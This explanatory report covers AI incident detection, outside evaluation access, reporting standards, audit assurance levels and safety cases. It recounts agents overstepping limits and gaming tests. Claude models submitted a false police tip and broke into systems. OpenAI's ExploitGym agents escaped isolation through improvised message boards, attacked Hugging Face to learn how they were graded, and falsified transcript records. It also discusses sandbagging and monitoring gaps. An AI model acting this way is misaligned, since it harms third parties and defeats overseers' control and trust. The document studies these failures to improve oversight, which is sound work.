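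Anthropic took about two months to notice. It told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the model had sent the form. The police had marked the tip as spam, and they called the delay "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved*, 2026).

The tip seems to have done little damage, but the case shows why outside reports are a poor substitute for a developer's own monitoring. The police saw the tip as one more useless message and had no reason to contact an AI company about it. The model also needed no hacking skill, so a monitor that checked only for cyberattacks would have missed it.

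Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw or got around a restriction to reach data that normally requires a fee. Some involved websites run by American government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and says it notified each agency. It does not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so readers must rely largely on Anthropic's own judgement of the impact.

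Even a deliberate search can miss an incident. After discovering that its models might have had internet access during hacking tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the AI agents used to find the relevant transcripts had overlooked a set. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling material for METR. The set contained a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released that model in February, so the break-in remained undetected for about half a year after launch.

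Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It is much better evidence than the first scan, mainly because it included training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking. But it began by looking for signs of internet access, so it did not cover every kind of harmful behaviour.

### Internal use is deployment too

The false tip and the break-ins all happened while developers were using or testing their own models. Staff often have a model for months before the public does, and they may give it more autonomy and fewer safeguards than the product will have. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

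The clearest example is the hacking incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn software weaknesses into working attacks. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

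The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions. METR thinks it was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked, because the agents had already found a way to generate the answers but wrongly believed that a grader would check how they had obtained them.

The behaviour had started at least two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent was given a task on 8 May that it could not complete, because the files it needed were online and it had no internet access. The agent tried to get out through a shared service that supplied software packages. On 12 May another agent left a note in the same service asking others for a missing file. More agents found such notes and began writing their own.

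Training then reinforced some of this. When a model reached the required result by exploiting its surroundings, the grader could reward it as if it had done the task properly. OpenAI later found that unauthorised probing of the computer system became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. Unauthorised communication stayed about as frequent overall, but serious cases, such as agents sharing prohibited data, increased sharply.

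OpenAI had several chances to react:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' activity in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop.
- On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the shared service. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

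The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the message board's significance at the time. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, four days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in and eight weeks after the internal team's observation. The company had the relevant evidence throughout, but nobody had put it together.

### Why a test of the final checkpoint would have missed it

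METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. OpenAI did not intend to release this model, so no outside pre-release test would have happened. If OpenAI had later decided to release it, the test would have come after the attack.

The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Agents also influenced one another. Six hours after one agent posted the first message on the main board, 76 were using it. An evaluator who ran agents separately on solvable tasks would have seen little of this behavior, and formulas that treat runs as independent would have underestimated how quickly one agent's discovery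 could spread.

A test of the finished product might even have been reassuring. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the harness and instructions it uses for customers could cut the model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is the company's own result and needs independent confirmation. If it is right, testing the model in the configuration customers use reveals little about the risk from the same model in a research environment.

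Final-checkpoint tests were of some use. Most of the other agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release. That model cheated in METR's June test, which gave some warning that it would look for shortcuts, but the test could not show what hundreds of agents would do together.

Apollo Research proposes that outsiders assess training runs as well as finished models. They would review confidential material and publish only their conclusion about whether training had encouraged a dangerous behaviour. Developers know their own training runs far better than any outsider could, but an evaluator who works with several companies can build expertise that a single developer has little commercial reason to acquire. Apollo Research acknowledges that this depends on such assessments becoming normal practice. Its embedded evaluators at OpenAI are already examining training and internal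 deployment.

### What the investigators could see

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

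For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This check is a good model for other investigations because it tests whether a company's records are complete instead of assuming they are.

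OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so the investigators could not query it. This meant they could not rerun the events under altered conditions, as UK AISI researchers did with Mythos 5. They also had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves.

Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave them to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR saw no sign that the investigating agents had lied but could not rule it out. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that the attacking agents had falsified, though METR found only small and obvious examples.

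The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The account of what happened in May therefore relies mostly on what OpenAI told the investigators. METR did see a transcript from 26 June that already mentioned a message board, and several OpenAI researchers said that the models had been improvising such boards since at least May. This evidence supports OpenAI's account, but it also came from OpenAI. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the investigation, although METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the redactions it describes.

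### Reporting duties

METR wants companies to log incidents of this kind and have outsiders investigate or review the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The law requires less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours, as The Paypers explains in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

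Both deadlines depend on the developer first finding out about the incident. Even if the New York rule had applied to the Philadelphia tip, it could have shortened only the time between Anthropic noticing the tip and reporting it, not the two months before that. Stricter deadlines therefore do little without good monitoring, and a developer that monitors less will have fewer incidents to report.

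The tip would probably not have counted as a report of a critical safety incident in California anyway. SB 53 defines such incidents mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could argue about whether the message board at OpenAI met that definition, since it arose in a test designed to measure hacking.

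Outsiders will learn fairly little from the California reports. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests and instead provides for an annual summary of anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027. Readers may learn how many incidents the state reviewed, but not necessarily which model was involved or what went wrong. A higher number could mean that systems failed more often, that people used them more, or that developers became better at noticing failures.

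Public accounts such as those by OpenAI and METR are far more informative, but the companies largely decide what goes into them. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar again asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic in its hacking tests before 23 July, a question Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed. The office also asked whether anyone had collected network logs and who was responsible for reviewing them. The answers would help show whether the company lacked the data to catch the break-ins sooner or had the data and did not look at it.

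## Reporting a result and judging somebody else's

OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of virology troubleshooting. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point out that OpenAI had asked for one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which offers the test, later recommended asking for every correct answer, a harder format in which o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but readers had no way of knowing that this format could hide a difference between the models.

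### What a reader needs to know

A report should first state its claim and whether that claim is about capability, propensity, safeguards or a comparison between models. Ideally it also states which result would have changed the conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an evaluator registers a threshold with an outside party before testing. Novices score 60% on an easy multiple-choice test, so a model that scores lower probably lacks expert-level laboratory skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has those skills, and harder tests would be needed. An evaluator who picks the threshold after testing can always find one that the model passes.

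The reader needs to know the exact version of the model, its instructions, tools and safeguards, and what access the evaluators had and for how long. The harness and the budget of tokens and attempts show how hard the evaluators tried. Scores also need a margin of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from ISED, Canada's industry ministry, describes a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model with 87 correct answers may be no better.

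When reporting validity checks, evaluators should state how many runs involved cheating or refusals and how they scored them, because the scoring can change the result substantially. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it counted cheating. The report should also disclose who paid and what the evaluators or the developer removed before publication. It should list what nobody tested, which is easy to omit because it produces no result.

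### Four standards compared

Several organisations have tried to standardise this. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 lists what outside evaluators should report. STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit deserves. The table describes AEF-1 as applied by SecureBio, which helped to write it.

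| Item | OpenAI's playbook | STREAM | AEF-1 at SecureBio | Assurance levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Capability, safeguards or comparison | Threat concerned; scores that would settle the question | Evaluations run | Scope and conclusions |
| System tested | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness, safeguards | Exact version, active safeguards | Configuration for each evaluation | From level 2, a check that it matches the deployed system |
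| Access and time | Not listed | Only the time for interpreting results before release | Access period and its effect on the conclusions | Part of each level's definition |
| Harness and budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time, cost | Elicitation methods, number of runs | Harness, tools, settings | Auditors choose their methods |
| Validity checks | Cheating, refusals, contamination, sandbagging, evaluation awareness | Quality of grading, uncertainty, human baseline | Private reserve tasks (SecureBio's own addition) | From level 2, repeats of the developer's tests and a search for sandbagging |
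| Redactions | Allowed for security or confidentiality | Outside party vouches for withheld details | Whether they affect the conclusions | Full report for the board and sometimes regulators |
| Funding and conflicts | Not listed | Not listed | Disclosed | Stricter rules at higher levels |
| What was not tested | How closely the test reflects the claim | Major limits on relevance | Gaps caused by poor access | What each level cannot detect |

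All four call for disclosure of what the evaluators tested, but allow some details to be kept secret. OpenAI's playbook is the most useful on harnesses and budgets, but a report could follow its whole list without mentioning that the evaluators had only three days. STREAM is the most thorough on grading and human baselines, but it covers only the reporting, so a clear account of a badly designed test can get full marks. AEF-1 covers the evaluator's independence, which OpenAI's playbook and STREAM leave out, but the assurance levels are stricter about it. SecureBio sometimes accepts a developer's money and discloses it, whereas assurance level 3 rules out payment by the company under audit. AEF-1 also requires "sufficient" technical access without defining it exactly, so the evaluator has to judge what is enough.

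Propensity is the biggest gap in the guidance. OpenAI's playbook sets it aside, and STREAM's first version covers only question sets about chemistry and biology. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, excludes tests of propensities, safeguards and agents from its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). That guidance also leaves out how to interpret the results. Evaluators therefore have much less guidance for reporting that a model does not scheme than for reporting a biology score.

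SecureBio says it follows AEF-1 in every assessment. For developers, following any of these standards is mostly voluntary. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, says of the companies, "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts."

### How much confidence an audit deserves

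The assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, are easy to confuse with the access levels, AL1 to AL3. Access levels describe what an evaluator can do with a model, while assurance levels describe how far a reader can rely on the conclusion. The two scales also don't match level for level, since AAL-1 already includes the scores behind a model's choice of words, which Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL2.

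| Level | Length | Main evidence | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, company statements | Abilities that need expert elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal records, interviews | Problems outside the sampled records; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
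| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described the two higher levels as not yet feasible. METR's later study of research speed at Anthropic resembles AAL-2 in some respects, since it lasted eleven weeks and used internal data and interviews. But the study examined only one question, while an AAL-2 audit would also cover safeguards and how the company makes decisions.

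A high assurance level does not mean a good result, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when they change, for example when the developer gives the model new tools.

### What developers' reports leave out

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score three developers' reports from spring 2025. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI's o3, 11 of 23 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. No report met the criteria for giving an example question, fully describing the elicitation, or stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusion.

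Some omissions made the results look less worrying. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. (On one test the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison is rough.)

STREAM appeared after these reports, so the developers could not have followed it. Three reports are also a small sample, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. But they chose companies that were already among the most open, so typical reports from the same period were probably worse.

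*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is much broader but less detailed. It collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the answer. For tests of agents, the records never included the evaluation's plan or limits. In 180 cases, a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average.

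These figures may exaggerate the problem, because much of the database comes from automatic conversion and copied leaderboards, which can miss details in a report's text. But readers who want to compare results face the same difficulty. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

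### What can stay secret

Publishing everything would be a mistake. A full account of how testers broke a model's safeguards would give attackers instructions, and some biology tests contain answers that nobody should post online. Published questions also tend to end up in training data. Even if developers exclude them, they can train on similar questions and raise the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. SecureBio therefore gives developers only summary scores. It also keeps some tasks entirely private and checks whether models do worse on these than on the tasks it shares.

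Trade secrets are a more awkward reason for withholding information, because the developer usually decides what counts as a trade secret. Elicitation methods can be commercially valuable, and Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence about its research speed because publishing it could help other developers. But a company could also use confidentiality to hide something embarrassing.

A reasonable compromise is for the report to name the kind of evidence withheld, the reason, who has seen it and whether the conclusion depends on it. For example, "We withheld the four attacks that got past the filters; a government institute has seen them, and our conclusion about the safeguards depends on them" is much more useful to readers than "We removed some confidential details."

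Existing rules contain parts of this. STREAM gives credit for a withheld detail if an independent party has seen it and vouches for it. SecureBio does not let developers remove results because they are unfavourable, and it states whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. ISED suggests different versions for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, which needs the details of any weakness to fix it. For UK AISI, what evaluators should share is still an open question. Naming the missing evidence helps readers decide how much to trust a conclusion, although they still cannot check it.

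### From results to a safety case

Even a complete report does not show whether the system is safe enough to use. Developers can address that question with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers use safety cases for other systems where failure could kill people. The developer breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that somebody can check.

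Suppose a developer wants to show that its chatbot will not substantially help a novice to make a biological weapon. It argues that a version without refusals scored well below human experts on laboratory questions, that the score reflects the model's real ability, that somebody with so little help would fail, and that the public system is no more capable than the tested one. The three obstacles enter this argument as assumptions:

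- Access: readers assume that the evaluators received the strongest version, had enough time to elicit its abilities, and tested the model that the developer later released.
- Opacity: nobody can read the model's knowledge from its weights, so the argument assumes that it did not hold back and that no better method would have drawn out more.
- Context: the argument assumes that scores on written questions predict what people can do in a laboratory, and that users will not add tools or training that make the model more helpful.

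Small doubts add up. If an argument needs five assumptions and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

This holds if the assumptions are independent. Even if they are not, the chance cannot exceed 25%, the sum of the five doubts. If an assumption is false, the argument no longer shows that the chatbot is safe, though it may still be safe.

A developer can strengthen the case with a second line of defence, such as filters that would block dangerous answers even if the model knew them. This helps most when the two defences rest on different assumptions. If the developer tested both the model's knowledge and its refusals in settings that the model recognised as tests, both results could be wrong for the same reason.

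*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors largely accept the company's claims without verifying them at AAL-1, verify most or all parts of its safety case at AAL-2, and verify every material part at AAL-3.

### Reading an invented report

The following report is invented, as are its evaluator and its model, Larch-2.

> Larch-2: no dangerous capability found.

The headline seems to cover every danger, but "found" depends on where the evaluators looked and how hard.

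> We tested whether Larch-2 can carry out cyberattacks on its own.

This rules out any conclusion about biology or sabotage. It also leaves out attacks in which a skilled person does the hardest part and the model does the rest.

> The developer gave us a near-final version for eight working days, with its public safeguards switched on.

Readers have to trust that the released version is similar to the one tested. Eight days is less than half the 20 days that the European code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. The safeguards are a bigger limitation, because a test run with them on can't show what Larch-2 could do for somebody who got around them.

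> Larch-2 made three attempts at each of ten expert-level tasks and completed none. Six of the 30 attempts ended in refusals.

A refusal is not evidence of inability, which leaves 24 attempts. If they were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be

1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 12%

A model with a 5% success rate would have about a 29% chance of failing all 24 attempts. Yet an attacker who gave it 50 tries would have a 92% chance of at least one success. The real upper bound on the success rate is probably higher than 12%, since attempts at the same task tend to fail together.

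> Each attempt had a limit of 5 million tokens in a standard harness. Fourteen attempts reached the limit.

More than half of the 24 attempts therefore stopped because the budget ran out. UK AISI found that no model could finish one of its long simulated attacks with less than 30 million tokens, so 5 million may have been far too few. The report also gives no reason to think the standard harness suited this model.

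> We read summaries of the model's reasoning and saw no sign of sandbagging.

Summaries can leave out the sentence that matters most. The evaluators also don't mention testing their method on a model known to sandbag, so this line adds little.

> The developer paid our costs and reviewed this report. We removed some confidential details.

The evaluators deserve credit for disclosing the payment, but they should also have said whether it depended on the result. Readers don't know what the evaluators removed, so they can't tell whether it would have changed the conclusion.

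The strongest conclusion that the report supports is much narrower than its headline:

> With its public safeguards on, a near-final version of Larch-2 completed none of ten expert-level hacking tasks in 30 attempts of up to 5 million tokens each. Six attempts ended in refusals and fourteen ran out of tokens. We do not know what the model could do without safeguards or with a larger budget.

This result is still useful. If the released version is similar, somebody with a small budget and no way around the safeguards would probably struggle to make it complete these tasks. To draw a stronger conclusion, the evaluators should repeat the six refused attempts on a helpful-only version and give the fourteen unfinished ones at least ten times as many tokens. A single success among those twenty attempts would overturn the main claim.
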